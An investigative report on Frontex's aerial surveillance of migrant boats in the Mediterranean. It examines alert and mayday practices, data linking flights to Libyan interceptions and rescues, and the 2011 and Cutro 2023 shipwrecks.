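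She also asked for a fundamental rights monitor to be present or on call during emergencies. No monitor had been in the room when Frontex first sighted two boats that later sank in 2023, killing many people. By 2025 monitors had full access and a system of standby shifts, according to the Fundamental Rights Officer's annual report (Frontex, 2026).

### How much is automated?

People plan the flight, steer the aircraft in for a closer look, judge from the video whether a boat is in danger and decide whom to tell. The procedure that Frontex described to the Ombudsman leaves none of these decisions to software. Software does help to track vessels and combine data from different sources, and an autopilot can hold a drone on course for hours.

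At a July 2025 meeting of EU rescue officials, one government welcomed Frontex's work on artificial intelligence, on condition that people stay in control during rescues, according to the European Commission's minutes, *7th meeting of the European Contact Group on Search and Rescue* (2025). Finding boats is the obvious job to automate first, since watching video of empty water for 14 hours is tedious and a tired person can miss things. A program that spotted more boats could help save lives, but under its present alert rules, Frontex would also tell Libyan forces about more of them.

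So far, drones and video links have mostly moved the people watching further from the boats. An officer who might once have watched a boat from the bridge of a frigate, with a crew to send, now watches it from Warsaw. The Ombudsman thought this must be extremely stressful, because staff may see people in mortal danger and know that someone else has the final say over the response.

### Drones on a patrol ship

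In summer 2026 Frontex tried running surveillance from a ship again. With the Italian Coast Guard, it flew two drones from the *Dattilo*, an offshore patrol vessel in the central Mediterranean. The drones, which take off and land vertically and weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, were the largest Frontex had flown from a patrol ship. The contractors Global SAT and Shield AI owned and operated them.

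Frontex (2026) reported that the drones flew for 150 hours between 27 June and 15 July, after equipment tests that began in mid-May. At the busiest point, they flew a combined 20 hours a day. They flew up to 150 kilometres from the ship and sent live video to its operations room and to command centres ashore. The crew could therefore see roughly nine times as far as the lookouts on the *Geo Barents*.

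With this arrangement, the people who find a boat can also rescue its passengers. Human Rights Watch had asked Frontex in 2023 to deploy its own ships wherever it flies aircraft, for this reason. A ship making 15 knots would still need more than five hours to cover 150 kilometres, but it could set off at once, without waiting for a rescue centre to find a vessel.

The trial was small. The rescue that Frontex described was an exercise held for senior officials on 8 July, in which a drone found an inflatable boat and helped coordinate its rescue. Frontex planned to share its findings with member states in the autumn. It describes the purpose as supporting all coast guard work, from monitoring traffic to search and rescue, so a permanent version would not necessarily patrol where migrant boats sink.

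### Who gets the alert

When Frontex finds a boat in distress in the Libyan region, it tells the rescue centres in Libya, Italy, Malta and Tunisia, which it says may speed up the rescue. The officers in the surveillance room give Frontex a direct link to rescue centres in their own countries, but it usually communicates with Tripoli by email.

Frontex sent Tripoli 484 notices about boats in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, and another 158 by August 2026. *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU* (Monroy, 2026) takes these figures from Frontex's answer to a question in the European Parliament. The answer also lists 704 sightings in the central Mediterranean in 2025. If each notice was about a different boat, Frontex told Tripoli about roughly two-thirds of the boats sighted.

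An older figure is much higher. Lighthouse Reports' *2,200 Frontex emails to Libya* found that Frontex had passed on boats' locations about 2,200 times in three years. That is more than 700 times a year, far more than the number of boats Frontex was detecting annually in the central Mediterranean, at least in 2021. The total probably includes several messages about the same boat, so the two figures don't show that Frontex now tells Libya less.

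Charities are not on the list, even when one of their ships is the closest vessel. Frontex told Özlem Demirel, a Left member of the European Parliament, that informing only state rescue centres "prevents confusion, duplication, or unsafe responses". To get around this, charities listen for mayday relays on channel 16, the international distress frequency, take reports from Alarm Phone, and follow Frontex's aircraft on tracking apps, hoping that a change of course will show where a boat is.

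This system often fails to alert nearby ships. On the day in July 2021 when the Malta drone circled the wooden boat, the rescue ship *Sea-Watch 3* was about 30 nautical miles to the south, taking 40 people off another boat. Frontex sent no mayday that day, and the ship's crew heard nothing from the agency about the wooden boat. They came upon it by chance hours later, as a Libyan patrol boat was intercepting it. Two oil tankers and a supply ship were also in the area, but none appears to have changed course.

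On 26 September 2026 a Sea-Watch plane picked up a radio message in which the pilot of the drone Falcon 1 confirmed giving the Libyan Coast Guard the position of an inflatable boat with about 65 people aboard. A coast guard crew then took them back to Libya. Frontex says it informs only Libya's rescue coordination centre. The message does not disprove this, since the pilot may have used "coast guard" loosely to mean the centre.

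### When Frontex sends a mayday

A mayday relay also reaches the charities' ships, unlike the emailed reports. Frontex told the Ombudsman that it sends one when it can verify an imminent danger to life and believes that the responsible rescue centre does not know about the emergency or is not yet responding. The team leader decides after consulting the national experts.

The second condition is odd, because Frontex reports every such boat to the responsible centre anyway. If the condition is taken literally, Frontex's own email to the centre could remove the reason for a mayday. In practice, team leaders have more discretion. They also consider whether the centre has taken charge, or can safely be assumed to have done so, and whether there is reason to doubt that its efforts will work.

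Frontex says it does not consider which country's rescue centre is responsible for a boat. It says this would mean auditing national authorities, which is outside its mandate. So a boat in the Libyan region gets the same treatment as one near Sicily, although people rescued near Sicily are normally taken to Italy and those rescued by a Libyan crew are taken to Libya. The Ombudsman found Frontex's general approach to maydays appropriate, but Frontex had no written guidelines on maydays at the time of her decision. She wanted it to publish guidelines that would take account of concerns about an authority's record.

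Frontex has a practical reason for limiting its maydays. On one day its aircraft surveyed 90 separate overcrowded boats, and staff argued that 90 maydays would leave rescue centres unable to tell which boats needed help first. That is a fair objection to a mayday for every boat, but Frontex could alert nearby ships in other ways. It could send a "pan-pan", the international radio signal for situations that are urgent but not immediately life-threatening, or copy rescue ships into its emails. The Ombudsman suggested that the guidelines might cover signals other than maydays.

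For years Frontex sent very few mayday alerts. In April 2022 its then director, Fabrice Leggeri, told Human Rights Watch that the agency used them only "in extreme cases". He counted 21 since the start of 2020. In 2021 alone, Frontex had made 433 detections in the central Mediterranean, of boats carrying 22,696 people. The mayday count covers more than two years, so if 2021 was typical, Frontex sent about two maydays for every 100 boats it detected.

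The numbers are now much higher.

| Period and flights | Area | Sightings | Mayday relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to April 2022 | Central Mediterranean | 433 (2021 only) | 21 |
| 2025, outside joint operations | All sea areas | 782 | 216 |
| 2025, joint operations | All sea areas | 69 | 6 |
| 2026 to mid-May, outside joint operations | All sea areas | 169 | 55 |
| 2026 to mid-May, joint operations | All sea areas | 26 | 5 |

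Outside joint operations, Frontex sent about 28 maydays per 100 sightings in 2025 and about 33 per 100 in early 2026. The comparison with the earlier period is rough because the newer figures include other seas and count only sightings connected with search and rescue. Crews can also send more than one mayday for the same boat, as they did on 30 March 2026. But most of the 2025 sightings seem to have been in the central Mediterranean, and the rise from fewer than one mayday a month to 18 is too big for differences in counting to explain.

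Gatti, who saw the change from his ship, told The Irish Times in 2024 that communication had improved after Leggeri resigned in 2022, and that maydays now went out to all ships. Frontex's advisory forum had recommended wider use of maydays in its report for 2022. Critics who still cite the 21 maydays are describing the agency under Leggeri.

They still have a case, because in 2025 Frontex sent more than twice as many notices to Tripoli as it sent maydays in all its sea areas together. Nearby ships therefore probably got no radio call about most of the boats reported to Tripoli. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch met Leggeri's successor, Hans Leijtens, to ask for more frequent maydays and for direct alerts to charity ships (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

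It is hard to find out what happened after each call. In *List of Mayday Relay calls issued by Frontex aerial assets*, Denaro asked Frontex in 2024 for the date and outcome of every mayday relay in the central Mediterranean since 2016. The agency replied that her request was too broad and asked her to suggest search keywords. Denaro noted that she had already given one, "mayday".

### Maydays without course or speed

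A mayday is much less useful if it gives only a boat's position. If the boat is travelling at five knots, it could be 20 nautical miles from that position after four hours. A captain who knows its course and speed can work out roughly where it will be and head there. If the captain doesn't have that information, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square nautical miles.

At least two Frontex maydays in July 2025 left out the boat's course and speed, according to research by the German newspaper *nd* and Sea-Watch in *Frontex withholds details about people in distress* (2026). On 5 July a Frontex drone found a boat with about 40 people aboard, and the rescue ship *Solidaire* set out to look for it. A week later the *Ocean Viking* headed for another boat, with about 75 people. Both calls gave a description of the boat, the estimated number of people and a position. A Sea-Watch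 plane asked for the course and speed over channel 16 but did not get them. The Libyan Coast Guard reached both boats before the rescue ships.

Frontex told Demirel that a mayday always includes course and speed, provided the crew can determine them reliably and the situation qualifies as an emergency. But when *nd* asked about the July cases, the agency said that international protocols do not require either detail in a mayday relay. Both statements could be true, but the second does not explain why the crews failed to supply the information when asked. Frontex also said it could not check what had happened because it neither records nor transcribes its radio traffic, although it films much of the sea.

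The researchers suspect that Frontex gave the missing details to the Libyans so that their patrol boats would arrive first. Frontex quite likely did share them, since its sighting reports include course and speed and go straight to the responsible rescue centre. The motive is much harder to establish from two radio calls. A crew may have left the details out because it was busy, unsure of the figures or keeping to the minimum. But even if nobody intended it, the rescue ships probably had less information than the patrol boats they were racing.

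### Frontex's defence

In March 2024, after a charity accused the Libyan Coast Guard of firing live bullets during a rescue, Leijtens argued for informing Libya. He told the Associated Press that international law requires Frontex to report a boat in trouble to the appropriate authorities, which in the Libyan region include the Libyans (Arab News, *EU's border agency has a duty to inform Libya's coast guard*, 2024). He said withholding the information would mean "playing with the lives of the migrants", since a ship that could have saved them might never set out, and called that "a gamble I will never take". Frontex told Lighthouse Reports that it shares the information "with a heavy heart".

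Jonas Grimheden, the agency's Fundamental Rights Officer, reaches much the same conclusion more reluctantly. He told The Irish Times that it would probably be better for the migrants, and for their rights, if the Libyans did not hear about them, but "highly problematic if they drown". If a boat looked fragile enough, he would want the first available crew to go, even a Libyan one. In its report for 2025, his office described aerial surveillance as critically important for saving lives, but it was seriously concerned about sharing sightings with countries accused of grave abuses against migrants. It wants safeguards from the first sighting until people land somewhere safe.

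There is a strong argument for telling Tripoli when a boat is sinking and only a Libyan vessel is near enough to help, but that does not explain why Frontex leaves other rescuers out. Frontex sends its reports to three other governments as well as Libya's, so it evidently does not believe that only the responsible centre may know. Including a charity ship on the same email would give people another chance of rescue without removing the Libyan one. There is a real risk of confusion, especially since Libyan crews have threatened and shot at rescuers, but a charity ship is surely safer if it knows where the Libyans are heading. Leijtens himself said it was important not to block cooperation with charities.

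He also said that Frontex lacks the mandate, money and equipment to carry out rescues. The mandate is his strongest reason, because member states regard rescue as their own responsibility. At the July 2025 meeting, one of them insisted that Frontex was a law enforcement body and not a rescue organisation. The agency does lack equipment, but partly because it chose aircraft when it could have leased ships. Money is his weakest reason, as Frontex had a budget of €922 million in 2024, the year he said this. Its aircraft can at least drop life rafts, which they did in three rescues in 2025 and the first months of 2026.

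## Does aerial surveillance lead to rescue or to return to Libya?

Leijtens's argument for alerting Libya holds only if somebody then saves people who might otherwise have drowned. Frontex does not publish the outcome of each sighting, so researchers have pieced outcomes together from flight tracks, leaked files and documents the agency released on request. By Frontex's own count, Libyan forces took back the passengers of about a sixth to a half of the boats that Frontex aircraft saw in the central Mediterranean, depending on the year. There is much less evidence about what happened to the people on the other boats.

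The most detailed work is the joint study by Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics. Human Rights Watch (2022) said Frontex had facilitated Libyan operations that returned about 10,000 people in 2021, almost a third of everyone Libyan forces brought back that year. The study also found that Libyan crews tended to stop more boats on days when Frontex's aircraft flew longer, and that the flights had no meaningful effect on the death rate.

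### How the researchers followed the aircraft

Frontex refused to let the researchers visit the situation centre or speak to operational staff. The researchers also sent it 30 freedom of information requests. In answering 27 of them, Frontex identified thousands of relevant documents but released only 86, many of them heavily redacted.

There is no public list of the aircraft that fly for Frontex, because private companies supply them. Border Forensics worked out which ones they were by comparing call signs and transponder codes with those that Sea-Watch and several journalists had already identified. It then bought the aircraft's position data for May 2020 to September 2022 from ADS-B Exchange, the only flight-tracking site that does not hide aircraft at their owners' request. The tracks have gaps because the site depends on ground receivers, and there are few near this stretch of sea.

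On most flights the aircraft flew back and forth in a regular search pattern. A loop, U-turn or sharp corner in that pattern suggests that the crew saw something and went to look. A loop does not prove that a migrant boat was there, since Frontex's crews also circle fishing boats and freighters. Border Forensics wrote software to find these turns across all the tracks, but had not finished this work when the study came out.

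The researchers therefore needed records of the boats themselves. Their main source was Frontex's incident database, the Joint Operations Reporting Application (JORA). An entry usually covers one boat and gives the date, the country of departure and the numbers of passengers and deaths, according to *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (2022), which used an earlier release of the data. JORA also includes rescues by charities and merchant ships. Border Forensics compared JORA with a classified report from the EU's diplomatic service and with figures from the UN agencies and the Maltese government, and acknowledges that these sources do not always agree.

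### 30 July 2021, hour by hour

The researchers reconstructed one day in detail, using the drone's track, Alarm Phone's call records, survivors' accounts and what Sea-Watch's crews saw from a ship and a plane. They could follow two boats through the day, a small wooden one that the Malta drone appears to have circled and a rubber dinghy carrying about 120 people.

| Time (GMT) | Boat | What happened |
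|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Wooden boat | The drone turns sharply west and loops, probably over the boat |
| About 06:30 | Dinghy | Alarm Phone gives the Italian and Maltese rescue centres and the charities the number of the satellite phone on board |
| 07:05 | Wooden boat | The drone turns back towards the place where it probably saw the boat |
| 08:00 | Wooden boat | The drone loops again, further along the boat's likely course |
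| 09:44 | Dinghy | A man on board tells Alarm Phone that the Libyan Coast Guard has called to ask for their position |
| 12:03 | Dinghy | The drone loops where the dinghy would have been on its way north |
| 12:28 | Wooden boat | The *Sea-Watch 3* comes within sight of the Libyan patrol boat *Ras Jadir* intercepting the boat |
| 14:15 | Dinghy | A Sea-Watch plane finds an empty, deflated rubber boat in the area |
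| Just before 18:20 | | The drone lands in Malta |
| 23:34 | | The *Ras Jadir* reaches Tripoli with 85 people |

The wooden boat is the better evidence that the drone mattered, because the drone had probably found it seven hours before the *Ras Jadir* caught it. But Human Rights Watch had no tracking data for either vessel. An official EU document lists four boats that the *Ras Jadir* took people off that day, but none of the listed positions seems to match where Sea-Watch's crew watched the chase. The researchers also found no survivor who had definitely been on the wooden boat. They can show that Frontex very likely knew about the boat and that a Libyan crew later arrived, but they have no message linking Frontex's knowledge to the crew's arrival.

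The interception looked little like a rescue. The wooden boat was inside Malta's search and rescue region and still under way, and it motored off when the patrol boat approached. The Libyan crew launched a fast inflatable to catch it and gave nobody a life jacket. Human Rights Watch concludes that the only purpose was to keep the men out of Europe. That is probably right about the crew's motives, but by the organisation's own broad test of distress, the men did need someone to pick them up. The stronger objection is that the crew took them back to Libya when a charity ship was close enough to see it happen.

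The dinghy appears in all the records, but it is a weaker example of the drone's influence. The Libyan Coast Guard had the number of the phone on board more than two hours before the drone looped in that area, so it knew about the dinghy from another source, quite possibly Alarm Phone's own alert, relayed by a European rescue centre. Human Rights Watch suspects that Italian or Maltese officials passed on the number. The Italian Coast Guard refused to give information about that day, and Malta's armed forces did not reply. The drone could still have helped the Libyans find the boat, since they were calling to ask where it was, and the passengers then restarted the engine and moved. The patrol boat *Zuwara* landed 121 people, including nine children, in Tripoli that day. They were almost certainly the dinghy's passengers.

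JORA shows that Frontex's aircraft detected five boats over the whole day, and that Libyan forces intercepted all five and took everyone back to Libya. The classified EU report also lists five interceptions, though the details do not fully match. The coordinates it gives for the interceptions fit at least three of the drone's unusual turns.

There were probably more boats than that. Four men told the researchers that Libyan forces had stopped them that day, and their accounts point to four further boats missing from every official log. Tesfay, a 21-year-old Eritrean, was below deck on a wooden boat with about 90 people when others told him a plane was circling. Il Post's *Nel Mediterraneo ormai i migranti si respingono con i droni* (2025) retells another survivor's account that a drone stayed overhead for about five minutes, circling once or twice, and that the Libyans came two hours later.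 A man named Robel said the crew that caught him beat him with rifle butts until he lost consciousness. None of these men could have known whose aircraft they saw or whom its operators told. But if Frontex saw their boats, its database understates its part in that day's interceptions.

### Do more flight hours lead to more interceptions?

Border Forensics compared flight hours with Libyan interceptions across 2021 and 2022, because one day cannot show how the flights affect interceptions in general. It calls the correlation "moderate-to-strong" and statistically significant, while Human Rights Watch calls it "moderate". Neither organisation's summary gives the correlation coefficient or mentions any control for the weather or the number of boats leaving Libya.

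Those omissions matter a great deal because calm weather could increase both flight hours and interceptions, even if Libyan authorities never read Frontex's messages. After a week of storms, smugglers might send out the boats they had been holding back, and Libyan crews might go on patrol. Frontex, which can read the same forecast, might also send up more aircraft.

Causation could also run in the other direction. Frontex's crews try to stay with the boats they find, so they may fly longer on days with many boats. Statistical significance resolves neither problem, because it only makes it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance.

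Border Forensics also found that interceptions and flight tracks cluster in the same parts of the sea. This could be because Frontex guides the patrol boats, or because aircraft and patrol boats both go where the migrants are. A more convincing test would compare days when Frontex flew more with days when it flew less, matched for waves and number of departures. An even better test would use days when an aircraft stayed on the ground for a reason unrelated to migration, such as a mechanical fault.

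The longer trend has the same weakness. Frontex's flight time over the central Mediterranean rose from 1,396 hours in 2018 to 2,869 in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Frontex Delivers Cruelty from the Skies* (2022), and Libyan forces returned nearly three times as many people in 2021 as in 2020. But Europe was also training and equipping the Libyan Coast Guard during those years. The correlation is compatible with the study's conclusion but adds little support to it, much less than the counts of individual boats do.

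### How many people did Libyan forces return after a Frontex sighting?

Border Forensics used JORA and other records to estimate that Frontex's aerial intelligence helped Libyan forces catch about 10,000 people in 2021, almost a third of the 32,400 they caught that year. Two figures from Frontex suggest that this estimate is about right. Frontex aircraft detected boats carrying 22,696 people that year, and 10,000 is 44 percent of that total. The agency also later told the European Parliament that Libyan patrol boats had picked up the passengers in almost half of its 2021 sightings. These checks are not fully independent, because all the figures draw at least partly on Frontex's own records, but the figures would be hard to reconcile if the estimate were badly wrong.

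Internal files from Operation IRINI, leaked in 2026, extended the count to more than five years. Fayol and Harari analysed the files in the French magazine *Revue21*, including a log of migrant boats from July 2019 to October 2024. They found that Libyan forces had stopped at least 452 boats, carrying 23,499 people, after a "first detection" by Frontex, usually from a plane or drone.

The log lists 1,053 Libyan interceptions involving 61,118 people. Frontex was therefore the first to detect 43 percent of these boats and 38 percent of the people on them. The two sets of numbers appear to cover the same period, since the journalists give 2019 to 2024 for the Frontex cases and the exact months for the full log.

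The 38 percent is probably too high as a share of all Libyan interceptions, because the log is far from complete and the missing cases probably include relatively few Frontex detections. The log covers 61,118 people over more than five years, but Libyan forces returned 32,400 in 2021 alone, more than 20,700 in roughly the first ten months of 2022 and 21,762 in 2024. An EU naval mission is more likely to miss a boat that a Libyan crew found by itself near the coast than one that a European aircraft had already reported. The figure of 23,499 people is more reliable as a minimum.

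Liminal, a group at the University of Bologna that investigates border violence, reached a similar total from JORA. It went through 319,000 records and identified 473 cases, involving more than 27,000 people between 2019 and 2023, in which Frontex detected a boat before Libyan or Tunisian units took it back. Including Tunisia may explain why its total is higher although it covers a shorter period. Giovanna Reder worked on both this study and the 2022 one, and both used JORA, so they are not independent. The IRINI files come from a different EU body, which makes the similar totals more persuasive, although IRINI may well have learned of some first detections from Frontex.

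Officials use different names for Libyan interceptions. The IRINI log lists them under rescues. Liminal found that Frontex labels the same kind of event "prevention of departure" in its JORA database, although a boat spotted from the air on the open sea has already departed.

The IRINI log also includes positions, so Fayol and Harari could check where the interceptions happened. In at least 54 cases, about one in twenty, Libyan crews were outside their own search and rescue region, as the *Ras Jadir* was on 30 July 2021. Most Libyan operations therefore took place in waters where Libya was formally responsible for coordinating rescue, and Frontex can reasonably argue that its duty to inform Tripoli applied there.

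### What Frontex told the European Parliament

More recent figures come from Frontex's answer to Özlem Demirel, which Monroy reports as follows.

| Period | Central Mediterranean sightings | Notices to Tripoli | Sightings that ended in Libyan interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 450 | Not given | Almost half |
| 2022 to 2024 | Not given | About half the 2025 number (2024 only) | 16 to 23% |
| 2025 | 704 | 484 | About one-third |
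| 2026, to 10 August | Not given | 158 | 106 cases, "almost half" |

In the 2026 row, Libyan forces acted on 106 of 158 notices, which is 67 percent, not almost half. The lower share makes sense if it refers to all Frontex sightings, including boats it did not report to Tripoli. Frontex would then have made roughly 220 to 230 sightings and reported about 70 percent of them to Libya, much the same proportion as in 2025.

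The rise looks steeper in a like-for-like comparison. One-third of 704 is about 235 boats. If Frontex reported all of them to Tripoli, Libyan crews picked up people after about half of the notices they received in 2025 and after two-thirds in 2026. Either the crews have become better at acting on the information, or Frontex now reports more boats within their reach.

Information-sharing rose sharply in 2025, as critics say, but in 2026 Frontex was sending notices at a little over half the 2025 rate. This seems to be mainly because there were fewer boats. Frontex (2026) recorded 55 percent fewer irregular crossings on the route in the first seven months of the year than in the same months of 2025.

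From 2022 to 2024, Libyan crews picked up at most a quarter of the boats that Frontex sighted, which is the strongest evidence against seeing the flights purely as a tool for interception. One likely reason is that many more boats were leaving from Tunisia, especially in 2023, and Libyan forces could not easily reach them. Tunisian patrols may have picked up some of the others. Even so, the same aircraft and much the same alert rules produced very different results from year to year, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on which patrol boats are at sea and how close they are.

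### Would Libyan crews have found these boats anyway?

All these counts record Libyan interceptions that followed a Frontex sighting, but they do not show how many of those boats the Libyans would have missed without it. A patrol crew can also find a boat by chance, hear about it from Italy or Malta, or get a phone call from someone ashore.

Libyan crews often intercept boats without Frontex's help. The estimate for 2021 links fewer than a third of the people they returned to Frontex's flights. Lighthouse Reports' *Frontex in the Central Mediterranean* examined 94 attempted crossings for which it could find at least some times, positions and numbers of people. The Libyan Coast Guard intercepted the boat in 56 of them. The reporters could prove that a Frontex aircraft was in the immediate vicinity in 20, and it was clearly the first to detect the boat in about a dozen. Lighthouse calls the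 sample representative, but it includes only cases that left enough evidence to study, so the proportions could be quite different across the whole sea. The tracking data is also patchy, so Frontex aircraft may have been present in cases where the data doesn't show them.

If Frontex's reports made a big difference, one might expect Libyan forces to catch the boats it sees more often than other boats. A rough comparison shows no clear sign of a large effect. In July 2026, Libyan forces took back about 45 percent of the people who either reached Italy or were returned to Libya, according to figures from borderline-europe (2026). That is close to the "almost half" of Frontex's sightings that ended in interception in the year to August. In 2025, Libyan forces returned 27,116 people, while Frontex's figures imply about 36,600 crossings on the route in the first seven months alone. The overall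 share returned that year was therefore below 43 percent, while about one-third of Frontex's sightings ended in interception.

But this check probably understates the effect of the flights. Libyan crews stop many boats close to their own coast before an aircraft can see them, which raises the overall share of boats stopped. A boat that Frontex finds far out at sea may already have got past the patrols, and would have had a much better chance of reaching Italy if nobody had reported it. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare boats at the same distance from Libya, some reported to Tripoli and some not.

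There is good reason to think that aerial sightings help patrol crews intercept boats. The small twin-engined plane that flies as Eagle 1 cruises at more than 500 kilometres an hour, according to Il Post, while the Italian Coast Guard's best-equipped rescue boats reach about 70. A position reported from the air can save a patrol crew hours of searching, and far from shore, losing those hours may mean the crew never catches the boat.

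The timing in some cases is also consistent with surveillance leading to return. *How Europe's Border Agency Works With Libya to Turn Back Migrants* (Urbina, 2021) describes a plane circling a raft carrying more than a hundred people about 70 miles north of Libya, at around five in the afternoon on 4 February 2021. The plane's camera was sending live pictures to Warsaw. Two hours later, a Libyan cutter caught up with the raft well outside Libyan waters and ordered it to stop. The survivor in Il Post remembered the same two-hour gap. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for hundreds of cases than for one or two.

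The information may also travel outside official notices. Lighthouse Reports, working with *Der Spiegel*, *Libération* and the German television programme *Monitor*, found WhatsApp groups in which participants shared boats' coordinates between Frontex and the Libyan Coast Guard. A phone message would be more useful to a patrol crew than an email to an office in Tripoli. Such messages would also be hard to reconcile with Frontex's denial of any cooperation with the Libyans.

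Frontex's sightings have probably caused a substantial number of people to be intercepted, mostly on boats far from the Libyan coast, but fewer than the full 10,000 in 2021 or the 23,499 in the IRINI log. Without the sightings, some of the people in those totals would still have been caught, and others might have drowned.

### How many people have the flights helped to rescue?

The large numbers behind Frontex's claim to support thousands of rescues a year are mostly counts of people sighted. In its May 2026 slides, Frontex counted 38,725 people in boats its aircraft sighted in connection with search and rescue during 2025, in all sea areas, and another 7,465 in the first months of 2026. The slides do not give the number of people rescued or the countries where they landed.

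Frontex's count of migrants spotted from the air in 2023 may be too high. In October 2023 the agency said its aircraft had spotted 130,000 migrants in the central Mediterranean so far that year, up 78 percent on the same period of 2022, Il Post reports. Arrivals had risen by only 49 percent, so if the figure is right, the aircraft were finding a growing share of the boats. But 130,000 is nearly six times the number detected from the air in all of 2021, and more than three times the 2025 figure for all sea areas combined. Frontex also uses "detections" for irregular border crossings however officials learn of them, so the 2023 figure may include people whom no Frontex aircraft saw. It may also count some people more than once.

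Still, it is quite plausible that thousands of people a year reach safety after a Frontex sighting. Libyan forces intercepted about a third of the boats sighted in the central Mediterranean in 2025, leaving around 470 that they did not intercept. At an average of about 45 people per sighting, those boats would have carried some 21,000 people. Some of the boats went back to Tunisia, some reached Italy without help, and crews may have logged others twice. Even if only a quarter of the 21,000 were rescued and taken to Europe, that would be more than 5,000 people.

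Independent counts of arrivals point to a smaller role, though not a negligible one. borderline-europe (2025) found that Frontex was involved in the rescue of 420 people who reached Italy in June 2025, or 6.5 percent of arrivals. It had no information about the rescue for nearly a fifth of that month's arrivals, so the true number may be higher. In July 2026, the 122 people rescued with Frontex's involvement made up 8 percent of arrivals. If those months were typical, Frontex would be involved in the rescue of about 1,500 to 5,000 people a year who reach Italy. But both were summer months, and the count does not separate aircraft from any ships working for Frontex.

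Border Forensics is more dismissive, saying JORA shows that the flights had "very little impact" on detecting boats whose passengers eventually landed in Italy or Malta. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 figures unless it means that the flights detected only a small share of everyone who landed there. Frontex's aircraft detected about 12,700 people that year who were not among the 10,000 returned to Libya, and many of them presumably reached Europe. But it is unclear whether the aircraft helped them get there, because an Italian patrol boat may already have been on its way.

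The claim that thousands were rescued also depends on what Frontex counts as a rescue. If Frontex includes Libyan interceptions, as IRINI's log does, the 10,000 people returned in 2021 would alone justify the claim.

The IRINI log gives an idea of who brings people to safety. Of the 350,628 people it lists, charities rescued 45,421, or 13 percent, and Libyan forces picked up 17 percent. The Italian fleet carried out more than half of the operations. Fayol and Harari add that the Libyan share grew over the years, and that most of this growth came out of the charities' share. They were able to determine how often Frontex had found the boat first in the Libyan cases, and the same log could presumably be used to calculate that number for the Italian and charity rescues. Comparing these figures would be the most direct test yet of Frontex's claim, and the agency could run it on its own database.

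## What happened when boats were seen and help came too late?

Some of the boats that aircraft find reach neither Italy nor a Libyan port. In five cases between 2011 and 2026, an aircraft saw a boat, or probably saw it, hours or days before people on board died. Investigators and campaigners examined these cases closely because they ended so badly, so the cases can show how rescues fail but not how often.

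### Two weeks adrift in 2011

The first case came two years before Mare Nostrum, during NATO's military campaign against the Gaddafi government, when many warships were already off Libya. On the night of 26 March 2011, 72 people left Tripoli in a rubber boat. A French military aircraft photographed them the next day. The passengers phoned Mussie Zerai, an Eritrean priest in Rome, who alerted the Italian Coast Guard. The rescue centre in Rome got the boat's position from the satellite phone company, broadcast it to ships in the area and informed Malta and NATO.

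A military helicopter then lowered water and biscuits to the passengers and flew away. The boat ran out of fuel and drifted. Survivors said that after about ten days they came close enough to a large warship to see its crew taking photographs, but the ship left. On 10 April the boat washed up near Zliten, back in Libya, with 11 people alive. Two of them died soon afterwards, bringing the death toll to 63.

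Tineke Strik investigated the case for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Her 2012 report, *Lives lost in the Mediterranean Sea*, found that Libya had no working rescue service at the time, and that the Rome centre sent out alerts about the boat without making sure that anyone went to it. Strik was told that the Spanish frigate *Méndez Núñez*, under NATO command, had been about 11 nautical miles away. Spain denied this, and NATO said it had no record of any ship under its command seeing the boat.

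The researchers Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani reconstructed the boat's drift from wind and current data and used satellite radar images to look for large ships nearby. They found that the boat had stayed inside NATO's maritime surveillance area for the whole two weeks. Survivors filed criminal complaints in France and Spain, but no court is known to have convicted anyone.

### Cutro, February 2023

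The wooden boat that broke up off the beach at Steccato di Cutro, in southern Italy, had come from Turkey with about 200 people aboard. At least 94 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The boat was in Italy's search and rescue region, and a Frontex plane had spotted it about six hours before the wreck.

The crew of a Frontex plane saw a boat roughly 40 nautical miles from the Italian coast at 22:26 on 25 February 2023. Frontex reported it to the Italian authorities about half an hour later. After the wreck, the agency said the boat had been sailing under its own power and showed no signs of distress, although the thermal camera suggested there were people below deck. The plane later ran low on fuel and turned back. According to Amnesty International's *Italy* (2023), the boat was wrecked metres from the beach at about 04:30 the next morning.

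Italian officials treated the report as a police matter and left the boat to the Guardia di Finanza, a force that deals with customs and financial crime and has its own patrol boats. Two patrol boats went out to intercept the boat but turned back in heavy seas. The coast guard did not start a rescue until the boat had broken up.

Six officers, two from the coast guard and four from the Guardia di Finanza, are on trial in Crotone for negligently causing a shipwreck and for multiple counts of manslaughter. The trial opened at the end of January 2026, and the court was still hearing witnesses in October. Much of the testimony concerns whether the boat looked as if it was in danger, whether the police boats could have reached it, and whether the coast guard should have gone instead.

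*Strage di Cutro* (Consuelo, 2026) reports that Gianluca D'Agostino, a naval captain, told the court in June that the boat had not appeared to be in danger. Frontex said the same in 2023. But Lighthouse Reports found that Frontex and the Italian authorities had information about the bad weather several hours before the wreck. A boat that is floating well at 22:30 can still be heading towards a shore where the waves will destroy it.

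The Guardia di Finanza's crews say rough seas kept them from reaching the boat. Men from the larger patrol vessel, the *Barbarisi*, testified that they could not go fast enough in those waves to intercept it and that bad weather had blinded their radar (Il Quotidiano del Sud, *Naufragio di Cutro, la versione dei finanzieri*, 2026). An engineer from the smaller vessel, the V5006, said that it could have kept going at 21:00 (Il Quotidiano del Sud, *Naufragio di Cutro, i finanzieri della motovedetta*, 2026). That was more than an hour before the Frontex sighting, so the engineer's statement shows only that the sea was still manageable earlier in the evening.

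If the crews are right about the waves, they may well have a good defence for turning back. But their account makes it much harder to argue that nobody had reason to worry about the migrants, because a sea too rough for a police patrol vessel was surely dangerous for an old wooden boat with about 200 people in it.

Rear Admiral Giuseppe Sciarrone, who commands the coast guard in Calabria, gave the most important testimony about what could have been done. He told the court that if he had known at a quarter past midnight, more than four hours before the wreck, that the Guardia di Finanza had a problem, the coast guard would have sent a merchant ship or a patrol boat to help. He also said the Guardia di Finanza had turned down an offer of help, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Naufragio di Cutro, il contrammiraglio Sciarrone* (2026). Sciarrone has an obvious interest in blaming the Guardia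 di Finanza, since two coast guard officers are on trial.

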